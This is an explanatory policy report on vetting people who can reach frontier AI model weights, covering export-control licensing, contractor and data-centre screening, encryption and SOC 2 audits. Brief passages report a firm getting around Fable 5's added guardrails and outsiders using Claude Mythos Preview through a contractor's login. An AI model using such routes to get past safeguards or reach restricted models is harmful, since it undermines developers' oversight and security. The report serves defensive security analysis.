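A lab that borrows this wording should be careful, because "continuing contact with nationals" covers anyone who phones a parent in their home country. Counting every such contact would again mean selecting people by origin. The lab could instead ask whether the person has had paid work, funding or a title from a foreign government, army or competitor, and whether anyone has asked them for information about the lab. Everyone who applies for the same access, including domestic candidates, should get the same questions. The lab can then check the answers against public sources and repeat the process every year or two.

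The lab would still consider relatives abroad, but more as a reason to protect an employee than to reject them. It might require a second person to approve each of the employee's requests for weights, as Anthropic says it does for everyone, so that the employee is less useful to anyone applying pressure. It could also tell staff whom to call if a stranger mentions their parents, and promise that they won't lose their job for calling, since otherwise an employee under pressure has good reason to say nothing.

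## What do export-licence records show about foreign nationals' access to AI technology?

Under US export law, an employer sometimes needs a government licence before it can share a particular technology with a foreign employee. This requirement does not currently cover model weights as such. If it did, federal files would name the foreign staff who could access them, and an official could compare those names with the lab's own list. For part of June 2026, however, the government did require a licence before foreign staff at one lab could use two of its models.

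### How the deemed-export rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export.

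Suppose a San Francisco lab hires an engineer on an H-1B visa to help design its own AI chips. She grew up in India and later became a British citizen.

The lab first has to decide whether she will see any "technology". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, define this as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Design files for a chip could qualify. Published papers do not, and neither do the results of fundamental research, which is work that scientists ordinarily publish. Source code, which people write, is covered, but object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, is not.

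Reading the files or discussing them counts as a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) mention both visual inspection that reveals the technology and oral or written exchanges. The regulations also cover "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys, and anyone who uses it to cause a release needs the same authorisation as for an export.

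The lab must then work out which country the technology is going to. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so showing the engineer a file would count as sending it to Britain even if her Indian citizenship were still valid. If her status were uncertain, BIS would look at her family, professional, financial and employment ties. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the separate rules for weapons, are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they count every country where a person has ever held citizenship, so under ITAR the lab would be exporting to India too.

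The lab needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to Britain and no exception applies. Much technology is classed as EAR99, which means it is subject to the regulations but not on the Commerce Control List, and it usually needs no licence. BIS does not regulate hiring, so the licence covers only the disclosure of technology to the engineer. The rule stops applying to her once she becomes a US permanent resident or citizen.

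A foreign national's employer abroad can also affect whether a licence is needed. The FAQs describe an Indian scientist on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, which names foreign bodies subject to special restrictions. Because he still works for the listed organisation, a US firm needs a licence to share with him technology that it could freely send to other Indians. If he had left the organisation, the firm would need a licence only for technology controlled for India. This is one of the few cases where the rule depends on a person's current ties, and the firm has to know about them to apply it.

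### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created 4E091, a control category for model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, and exporting their weights to any country required a licence, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. BIS would presume approval for exports to a group of allied countries and denial for the rest. The category excluded models whose weights anyone can download, and closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best of those, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

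Even this rule would have revealed little about lab staff because, according to ArentFox Schiff, it required no licence for deemed exports. A lab would have needed permission to send weights to a company abroad but not to let a foreign engineer administer them in San Francisco.

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that BIS officials were told not to enforce it. The category for model weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). There are therefore probably no licence files on weights from the 22 months the category existed.

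The rule that removed the weights category restricts advanced chips for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It does not replace the category.

### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an "individually-validated license" for any export of its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including deemed exports, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that he cited the risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

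The immediate cause of the order was a company's report to the government that it could get around the extra guardrails on Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for public use. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the company as Amazon. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities found with the technique minor and said that other public models could find them too. Although the report had nothing to do with staff, the order applied to all foreign nationals, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, and because the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, it switched both models off for all customers.

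It is unclear whether the order covered permanent residents. Anthropic and Lutnick both wrote of foreign "nationals", which ordinarily includes them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as covering foreign "persons", a term that excludes them in the regulations. The second reading fits better with the law Lutnick cited. No lab publishes how many foreign staff it has, so outsiders can't tell how many people the order affected under either reading.

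Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. The same letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for releasing that model "to Anthropic's foreign national employees", but did not drop it for Fable 5. For four days, the company's foreign staff could apparently use the more dangerous model but not the one with extra guardrails. The exemption covered all of them, whatever their nationality or job, so it does not show how well Anthropic had vetted any of them.

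Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. He wrote in a post that a licence was no longer required for either model, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future releases, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

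### Was the letter lawful?

Mayer Brown doubts that existing law covers everything the letter did. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The letter also did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the definition of technology depends on such an item. Mayer Brown accepts that fear of foreign military intelligence has some factual basis, but says that requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world on those grounds is unprecedented.

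An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The dispute matters for staff because many more people use a lab's models than handle its weights. Under the older opinions, a foreign researcher who types questions into an unreleased model receives an export only if the answers contain controlled technology. Under the letter's approach, the Commerce Department can require a licence for each such researcher with a day's notice or less.

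The ordinary deemed-export rule currently applies, so a lab needs a licence to show a foreign employee controlled technology, such as some chip designs, if exporting it to the employee's country would require one. No control category specifically covers model weights, and no order requires a licence for foreign staff to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

### Licence applications and conditions

A lab that needs a licence must apply to BIS separately for each person, and BIS returns any application that lists several. The lab supplies the person's passport, visa and work authorisation, and explains what technology they will see, where, and for what purpose. The person's résumé must list their degrees, jobs, publications, military service and all citizenships, and must explain any gaps. BIS uses this information to judge the risk that the person will divert the technology. It approves the application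 if it finds no unacceptable risk and the lab accepts the conditions.

Standard licence conditions require the employer to report each year whether the foreign national's job or immigration status has changed. The foreign national must also promise in writing not to pass the technology on without authorisation. The US Bureau of Industry and Security says in its guidelines that employers often report "no change" when the person's documents have expired.

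The licence file shows what the lab told the government about one engineer. The questions about military service and unexplained gaps go further than many commercial background checks. But the lab supplies the answers, and the guidelines do not ask it to show that it confirmed them with universities or former employers. An approval therefore shows that BIS allowed the disclosure, but not that the lab verified the engineer's résumé.

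### Technology control plans

The lab must attach a technology control plan to its licence application. The plan is the lab's written procedure for who may reach export-controlled technology and on what conditions. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and self-evaluation. The plan may be the most useful document for a reviewer interested in vetting, because it must describe how the lab screens people. The reviewer still has to compare it with what the lab does. A lab that has not applied for a licence may have no plan, although it can write one voluntarily.

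### The visa certification

An employer that sponsors a foreign worker for certain visas, including the H-1B, files Form I-129 with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). On the form, the employer certifies whether it needs an export licence to release technology to the worker, as New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains. If a licence is needed, the employer promises to withhold the technology from the worker until it has the licence.

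This certification covers far more people than licences do, since the employer must complete it even when no licence is needed. It records a legal judgment about a planned job on the day of filing and involves no check of the worker's past. If the engineer moves to the chip team a year later, the old answer may be wrong. The public H-1B figures for OpenAI and Anthropic don't show employers' answers, because they come from an earlier Labor Department filing that does not include the question. A recent graduate working on a student visa usually has no I-129.

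### Disclosures and totals

A company that discovers it has released controlled technology without a licence can report itself to BIS, which may then reduce the penalty. If the case ends in a penalty, BIS publishes the order, but many disclosures end with a warning letter or no action. A lab with no published case may have followed the rules, failed to notice a breach, or reported one and received no penalty.

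BIS has also published totals of deemed-export licences. These combine AI companies with chip makers, aerospace firms and universities, and do not name the applicants. A rise in the total could result from more foreign hiring, a new export control or more careful employers.

| Record | Who holds it | Is it confidential by law? | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application and decision | BIS and the employer | Yes, in the government's hands | BIS allowed one person to receive specified technology |
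| Yearly report on a licence holder | BIS and the employer | Yes, in the government's hands | What the employer said about the person's job and visa |
| Technology control plan | The employer, and BIS if there is an application | Only the government's copy | The employer has a written screening procedure |
| I-129 certification | USCIS and the employer | Privacy and business exemptions probably protect it | The employer answered the licence question for one job |
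| Voluntary disclosure | BIS and the company | Yes, unless a penalty makes the case public | The company found and reported a possible breach |
| Published licence totals | Anyone | No | How many licences BIS handled across all industries |

The main confidentiality rule, section 4820(h) of title 50 of the US Code, exempts licence applications, decisions and information from investigations from freedom-of-information requests unless the commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees with jurisdiction can ask for the files, but journalists and researchers can't. The rule restricts the government, so it doesn't stop a lab from showing a reviewer its own application, though the engineer's privacy rights still apply.

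### People and technology outside the files

Suppose a reviewer could obtain all of these records for a lab where 200 staff have access to model weights: 120 US citizens, 40 permanent residents and 40 visa holders. Even if weights needed a licence for every nationality, the licences would cover only the visa holders, or 20 per cent of the staff. Under the present rules there may be no licences at all, since no category covers weights. A few visa holders might have licences for chip designs, but those would not show whether the lab had considered their access to the model.

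Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan, both permanent residents, would have been in the 80 per cent. If Google had held a deemed-export licence for Ding's earlier work, BIS would have ended the yearly reports when he got his green card, before the first upload. Permanent residence made him a US person for export purposes, but it did not show whether his ties to China had changed.

The EAR's use of a person's most recent citizenship can lead to a similar result for people the licensing rules do cover. A researcher who left China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. That is sensible for most people in her position, but if the technology needs no licence for Canada, BIS would not routinely ask whether she still has ties to a Chinese institute.

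A low number of licences could therefore mean that a lab keeps foreign staff away from controlled technology, that it has little such technology, that most of its foreign-born staff have green cards, or that it has ignored the rule.

### Khawam and Schnabel's proposal

In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel argue that every frontier lab whose foreign staff might access controlled information should have a technology control plan, even though no rule covers model weights. They reason that a model can produce controlled information on demand. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help someone build a biological weapon may receive an export-controlled answer, and their earlier research concluded that this can happen in some cases. A lab would therefore have to monitor what the model writes as well as who opens the files. Khawam and Schnabel recommend logging the inputs and outputs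 of internal models.

The plan would include graded vetting, from a status and watch-list check for most foreign employees to the closest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards. The lab would assess that top tier using some of the government's criteria for security clearances, including foreign influence and financial vulnerability. It would also use a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, meaning automated, repeated checks of records on people who already have access.

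This plan would create records that are missing today, including a list of roles, the level of vetting for each, and a decision on each person. The lab would own these records, so outsiders would still need its cooperation to see them. Because the plan is an export-control measure, it would not cover citizens or permanent residents. A lab worried about theft of its weights should apply the top tier of vetting to everyone who can move the weights, whatever their nationality. That would also cover someone in Ding's position.

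The proposal works less well for Chinese nationals. Exceptions in the EAR let labs release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but none covers China, which Khawam and Schnabel call the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. The lab must apply separately for each Chinese employee who needs the technology and keep that person off the work while BIS decides. Khawam and Schnabel expect a good plan to limit this to a few roles. That seems plausible for chip designs, which a lab can keep in a separate folder, but less so for a general-purpose model that might produce controlled information in answer to many different questions.

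ITAR is stricter still, because its policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A lab can't always know beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under ITAR or the EAR. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that labs would probably have to exclude Chinese nationals from work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, such as certain chemical and biological tests, though not from the models in general.

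This exclusion conflicts with their principle that contacts and conduct should decide who gets access. A Chinese researcher on an H-1B visa could pass the most thorough review and still be barred from the tests. Because ITAR also counts past citizenships, a researcher who gave up Chinese citizenship and became Canadian could be barred too. A Chinese citizen with a green card could run the tests without a licence, even if nobody had ever asked about her contacts.

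## Who vets the contractors and data-center workers who can reach the weights?

Some of the people who could reach a lab's model weights work for other companies. Staffing agencies supply engineers, specialist firms test models or write training examples, and cloud companies run the data centers. These firms usually screen their own workers, and a lab that contracts with them may never see a worker's file.

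Outside workers can have administrative or physical reach. Administrative reach means having an account that can open, copy or reconfigure something, often from anywhere in the world. Physical reach means being able to touch the machines. The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts vary.

| Workers | Reach | Usual employer | Who usually screens them | What the lab usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
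| Staffing-agency engineers | Administrative, sometimes the same as an employee's | The agency | The agency, through a screening vendor | A name and a confirmation that the person passed |
| Model evaluators | Administrative, normally to use a model but not to copy it | A testing firm | The testing firm | A list of accounts and a log of their questions to the model |
| Data labellers | Administrative, to tasks and sample answers | A labelling firm, or themselves as freelancers | The labelling firm | Finished work and a worker number |
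| Cloud administrators | Administrative, to servers, storage and networks | The cloud company or its subcontractor | Their employer | Audit reports and some access logs |
| Data centre technicians and hardware repairers | Physical, to the machines | The cloud company, its landlord or the hardware maker | Their employer | Little beyond audit reports |
| Guards and cleaners | Physical, to the building | A contractor of the landlord or cloud company | Their employer | Usually nothing |

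An agency engineer who administers the lab's storage can copy weights as easily as an employee in the same job, so the lab has no reason to vet her less. Evaluators and labellers can rarely reach the weights, but some evaluators use a more dangerous model than the public does. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, explains that labs often give staff and evaluators "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Labellers may work from home in many countries, which makes it hard to confirm who is doing the work, as KnowBe4 found with a single remote employee.

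A data-centre technician may replace failed drives every day, and a cleaner needs no technical skill to plug a small device into the back of a machine. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that researchers sometimes still kept weights outside those buildings, on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to scale this back.

### How a contract passes the duty down

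Suppose a lab's contract requires a cloud company to screen everyone who can enter the hall where the lab's servers run. The cloud company rents the hall from a landlord, the landlord hires a security firm, and the security firm fills its night shifts through a temp agency. A night guard then works for a company four contracts away from the lab, and the screening requirement covers the guard only if each of the three later contracts repeats it. If nine in ten contracts do so at each step, the requirement covers about 73 per cent of the workers at the end of such chains (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

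The vetting requirement can also weaken as it passes from one contract to the next. The lab's contract may require a seven-year search of criminal records, while the landlord's requires only "appropriate background checks" and the security firm's only "suitable staff". The lab ordinarily can't enforce its own terms against the temp agency because the two have no contract.

A right-to-audit clause lets a customer inspect a supplier's records. For a lab to check how contractors were vetted, the clause would have to cover subcontractors and screening records, and the lab would have to use it. Large cloud companies have too many customers to let each one inspect, so they generally offer an auditor's report instead, which may leave out the cloud company's own suppliers.

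A lab's lawyers may also advise it not to review contractors' background checks itself. Under US employment law, a client that has enough control over a supplier's workers can count as their joint employer, which can make it liable for unpaid wages or discrimination. The tests differ between statutes, but they commonly consider who hires, fires, supervises and pays the workers. A lab that read every guard's background report and chose who could work would look more like an employer than one that accepted the supplier's assurance. The lab could limit this risk by setting the standard for the role, asking for proof that each worker met it, and refusing a badge or login to anyone who didn't, while leaving the supplier to decide whether to keep employing that person.

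Control PS-3 in NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them under conditions the organisation sets. PS-7 requires the organisation to write down its requirements for outside suppliers' staff, have suppliers report when someone with a badge or login leaves, and monitor whether suppliers comply. NIST does not specify how thorough the checks must be.

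### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its skill at attacking computer systems, and planned to let a limited number of companies test it. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They were still using the model regularly when Bloomberg reported the access two weeks later, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

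Two suppliers seem to have been involved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. The accounts describe people using the model and do not include any claim that they copied its weights.

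They also don't mention what screening the contractor's employee had passed or who had carried it out. Better screening might not have helped, because people got in through someone else's account, as in the Hacktron break-in at OpenAI. If the group had to guess where the model was, the login probably worked on a model that nobody had assigned to that employee. Separate permission for each model would have made the guess useless, and tying the login to one company device would have made it harder to share. Anthropic didn't say in its statement whether its monitoring had noticed two weeks of use by strangers.

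*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this perhaps the most significant of several security lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. Its main recommendation is that developers list every model they use internally, including helpful-only versions, and protect the riskier ones more strongly. Such a list would also help with vetting, because a lab needs to know which models a contractor's staff can reach before it can decide how closely to check those staff.

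### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department requires anyone who handles its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the systems that hold this data. Microsoft reconciled this with the rule by placing an American with a security clearance, called a digital escort, between the engineer and the system.

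An engineer in China would file a request for work such as updating a firewall. An escort in the United States would accept it and meet the engineer on a video call. The engineer would then send the commands, and the escort would copy them into the federal cloud.

Many of the escorts worked for staffing firms. A team of about 50 at one firm, Insight Global, handled hundreds of these sessions a month with engineers in China. A January 2025 job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a secret-level clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical abilities in interviews and trained them.

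Everyone who typed a command into the system had therefore passed a government investigation. The investigation assessed whether these escorts were trustworthy, but their job was to judge whether an expert's commands were safe. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He thought their value was in providing "a recording and a witness", and that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, said training and audit logs kept the remaining risk minimal. One escort said an attack would eventually be discovered but couldn't say whether that would happen before it did damage.

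NIST guidance already called for escorts who are "technically qualified" as well as cleared when maintenance staff lack clearances or are not citizens. ProPublica found no proof that an escorted engineer had ever attacked a government system, but said it is difficult to know.

### What the Pentagon had read

Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, the plan explains that a screened operator escorts "non-screened personnel" who need access. It does not mention that these people included foreigners working in China, or that the escorts could work for a staffing firm. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan.

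John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called this a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". A reviewer of an AI lab would ask which workers are unscreened, where they work, who employs them, and what the person watching them knows about the work.

Microsoft paid a firm called Kratos to assess its compliance, as the government's process allows. Microsoft had demonstrated escorting to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that the company was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos "vehemently" denied this and said that an independent industry body audits its impartiality.

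Federal reviewers sometimes approve products without the documents they asked for. FedRAMP, which has approved cloud services for federal agencies since 2011, began questioning Microsoft about the security of another government cloud product in 2020. According to ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, its reviewers still complained in late 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation", but the programme approved the product with a warning to agencies. If the US government can't get full records from a supplier that earns substantial revenue from it, a start-up renting a few thousand chips is unlikely to do better. A frontier lab that spends billions with one cloud company has more leverage, especially before it signs a contract.

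### What changed

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within days of ProPublica's first report. After ProPublica found a similar arrangement for a cloud service used by civilian agencies, including parts of the Justice and Treasury departments, Microsoft suggested that it would do the same there.

Since September 2025 the Pentagon has allowed only staff from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems, according to ProPublica, and has required escorts to be technically qualified in the technology they supervise. Providers must also keep logs that record each command and identify the escort, the escorted person and that person's country of origin. The logging rule is the most useful of these for a reviewer, who can check the commands without relying on the escort's memory.

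Congress went further in December. The annual defence policy law now bans people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud, even if an American supervises the work, and requires yearly briefings on how well the controls work, as ProPublica reported. Summaries differ on whom the ban covers. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of those countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located there. A Chinese citizen in Seattle would be banned only under the first description, and an American living in Shanghai only under the second.

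In March 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began auditing contractors in countries of concern who have access to the Pentagon's cloud (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors*, 2026).

The department sorts cloud data into numbered impact levels. Levels 4 and 5 include sensitive unclassified material that supports military operations, and level 6 is for classified information. InfusionPoints (2026), a company that advises cloud providers, says the rules for levels 4, 5 and 6 are now based on a Tier 3 investigation, a federal background check. Level 6 also requires US citizenship, eligibility for classified access and a need to know. A Tier 3 investigation doesn't grant classified access by itself.

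### Do these rules protect an AI lab's weights?

The government's rules for cloud staff apply to services the government buys. A lab that rents ordinary commercial servers can't assume the people who run them have passed the same checks, even when the same company also runs the government's services.

The cloud companies' public answers about escorting have the same limit. Amazon Web Services told ProPublica that it "does not use personnel in China to support federal contracts". Oracle said it uses no Chinese support for US federal customers. Google said its public-sector arm has no escort programme and that staff who support its sensitive systems meet the government's "location, citizenship and security clearance requirements". All three were answering a question about government work. Their answers do not cover commercial customers such as AI labs, the checks that technicians, guards and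 cleaners must pass, or specialist companies that rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the defence secretary to write a security framework for AI systems that the Pentagon buys and to make contractors follow it. The section explicitly covers model weights and applies to companies that store or host a model as well as those that develop it, so it could bind a cloud company directly instead of through the lab's contract. The strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems.

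The section says less about people. It directs the secretary to cover insider risks from "the workforce of the Department of Defense" but doesn't mention contractors' workers, though a framework meant to prevent theft would almost certainly have to cover them. It also covers only AI that the department acquires, so it wouldn't apply to a lab's most capable unreleased model unless the lab had a contract to supply that model.

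### Encrypting the weights

Encryption reduces the number of outside workers a lab must trust. If the lab encrypts the stored weights and keeps the key, a technician who steals a drive can't read them. But the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, and whoever controls the server may be able to read them from its memory. That could include the cloud company's administrators.

Confidential computing, a feature of some recent processors and AI chips, is meant to remove this opportunity. The server starts with a protected area of memory that the cloud company's software can't read. The chip then produces a signed report of the software loaded there. The lab's key service compares the report with a list of approved software and sends the decryption key only if they match. If an administrator had swapped in a program that copied the weights, the report wouldn't match and the service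 wouldn't send the key.

This helps most against cloud administrators, who have broad access and can work remotely. It helps less against a skilled technician, because someone who can open a running server may attach equipment between the processor and its memory. Chip makers' security promises have generally excluded such physical attacks. A lab would still want the cloud company to screen the technicians, film the hall and have two people present whenever anyone opens a machine that holds its weights. It could worry less about guards and cleaners, as long as they can't open the racks or let in someone who can.

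Encryption would not have stopped the people who used Mythos Preview, because they had a working login and needed only the model's answers. It also doesn't protect copies on laptops or prevent a technician from damaging the machines.

It also gives more power to whoever maintains the key service and the list of approved software. Anyone who controlled both could approve a program that copies the weights, and the chip would report that program accurately. If the lab gives this work to an agency engineer, it should vet her as thoroughly as its own staff with access to the weights, and ask for more evidence than the agency's confirmation that she passed.

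## What do SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates prove about staff screening?

Customers who ask a supplier to prove that it screens its staff rarely see personnel files. The supplier usually offers a SOC 2 report, which is written by an accountant, or a certificate for the international security standard ISO 27001. Both are better evidence than a sentence in a company's safety framework, because an outside auditor has examined the company. But a clean SOC 2 report normally proves only that the company ran some kind of background check on most of its recent hires, and an ISO 27001 certificate alone proves less.

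### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, writes the SOC 2 criteria. A company's managers describe the system they want examined and choose the controls, or safeguards, they rely on to meet the criteria. They then hire an accounting firm to examine those controls.

The company had even more freedom under SAS 70, the standard that SOC 2 replaced in 2010. SAS 70 had no set criteria, so the auditor looked only at what the company put forward, according to *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* by Zeltser, a security executive. Zeltser adds that under SOC 2 the company still chooses the auditor and decides which systems the report covers.

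SOC 2 has five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and a company can choose security alone. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of report that the company can choose between. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls are well designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period and lists each test with its result. A SOC 3 report gives the opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the list of tests. Anyone checking whether the company screened people therefore needs the Type 2 report.

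Two SOC 2 criteria bear on staff vetting. CC1.1 covers the company's commitment to integrity and ethical values, and CC1.4 covers attracting, developing and keeping competent people. Under CC1.4, the AICPA suggests that a company consider the background of employees, contractors and suppliers' workers when deciding whether to employ or keep them. This suggestion is only a "point of focus", and the AICPA does not require an assessment of whether the company has addressed each point of focus. In principle, a company could get a clean opinion without any background checks if its other controls met the criterion.

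Companies commonly list a background check anyway, and the auditor then tests the check as the company described it. If the description covers only employees, the auditor has no reason to ask about contractors.

### A test from a published report

CDCK, the company behind the forum software Discourse, has put its Type 2 report online. The *SOC 2 Report for the Discourse Software as a Service (SaaS) System* (2026) covers the year to May 31, 2026. One of the company's controls reads, "Background checks are performed for employees as a component of the hiring process." The auditor, Schellman, inspected the completed background checks for a sample of the employees hired during the year and reported "No exceptions noted."

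The same test at an AI lab would go roughly like this. The auditor asks for a list of everyone hired during the period, preferably straight from the personnel system so that nobody can leave out a name. The auditor picks, say, 25 people, and the lab provides proof of a completed check for each. That proof may be only a dated confirmation from the vendor, since privacy law can limit who reads the findings. If the lab has promised to finish checks before people start work, the auditor compares the two dates. An engineer who started on March 2 and whose check came back on March 20 would be an exception, which the auditor would record next to the test.

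An auditor can find an exception and still give a clean opinion. Schellman explains that a deviation in one test is not always a weakness in the whole system of controls. Management can also reply to exceptions in a separate section, which the auditor does not verify. OneMeta's Type 2 report, which is also public, has such a section. A reader who looks only at the auditor's opinion would miss the exceptions and management's replies.

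CDCK's control does not require the check to be finished before the employee starts work, since a later check could still count as "a component of the hiring process". The timing matters a great deal for a lab that gives new administrators access to its model weights in their first week.

A second public report comes from METR, a model evaluator that handles confidential information about unreleased models. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) contains the control "The company performs background checks on new employees" and names Checkr as the vendor. Because this is a Type 1 report, the auditor judged the design of the controls as of August 1, 2025 and did not test whether METR had carried out the checks. METR requires contractors to sign a confidentiality agreement, but the report's sentence on background checks covers only employees.

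### What a sample of 25 can show

Schellman does not give its sample sizes. It says it sets them using professional judgment and sometimes tests everyone when the group is small. Suppose an auditor picks 25 new hires at random and finds a completed check for each.

If a company failed to screen a share *p* of its new hires, the chance that 25 randomly chosen files would all be in order is (1 − *p*)^25. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 11 per cent, or one new hire in nine. A clean sample of 25 is therefore consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 11 per cent. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero.

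A single exception among the 25 raises the limit to about 18 per cent.

An auditor using a sample this small is likely to detect widespread failure but miss a handful of unchecked people. If the company had skipped checks on a fifth of its new hires, the auditor would find at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. But if 10 of a lab's 3,000 staff had never been checked, an auditor who randomly sampled 25 of the 3,000 would have only about an 8 per cent chance of finding any of them (1 − (2,990/3,000)^25).

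| Files the auditor checks, out of 3,000 | Highest miss rate consistent with no exceptions, at 95 per cent confidence | Chance of finding at least one of 10 unscreened people |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 60 | 5 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 775 | 0.3 per cent | 95 per cent |

Real audits are probably less likely to find unscreened staff than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, auditors usually draw the sample from recent hires. If 600 of the 3,000 joined during the audit period, and only one of the 10 unscreened people is among them, the chance of finding that person is 25 in 600, or about 4 per cent. Second, the formula assumes a random sample, but Schellman says it sometimes selects items by judgment.

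For most purposes an auditor can reasonably ignore 10 unchecked people in 3,000, since a company that occasionally forgets to check a salesperson will probably come to no harm. But a lab could lose its model weights to one person. If 200 of the 3,000 staff have access to the weights, a random sample of 25 would include fewer than two of them on average, so the audit would provide almost no evidence about the group that matters most. The lab could solve this by asking its auditor to test all 200.

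### What the auditor does not test

Even an auditor who checked every file would mostly be confirming that a background check exists. CDCK's control does not specify what a check includes, so a search of one county's court records would satisfy it. The same one-sentence control covers staff in 26 countries, where employers can lawfully obtain very different records.

The auditor's test also doesn't measure whether the checks are accurate. KnowBe4's background check on a North Korean impostor it hired came back clear. An auditor who sampled his file would have found a completed check and noted no exception.

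An auditor who tests whether a lab runs background checks does not judge its hiring decisions. Suppose a lab's vendor reports that a candidate was convicted of stealing a former employer's source code, and the lab hires him to administer its storage without anyone discussing the conviction. The lab has still performed a background check, as its control requires. The audit would catch this only if the control also required a named person to review adverse findings and record a reason for the decision.

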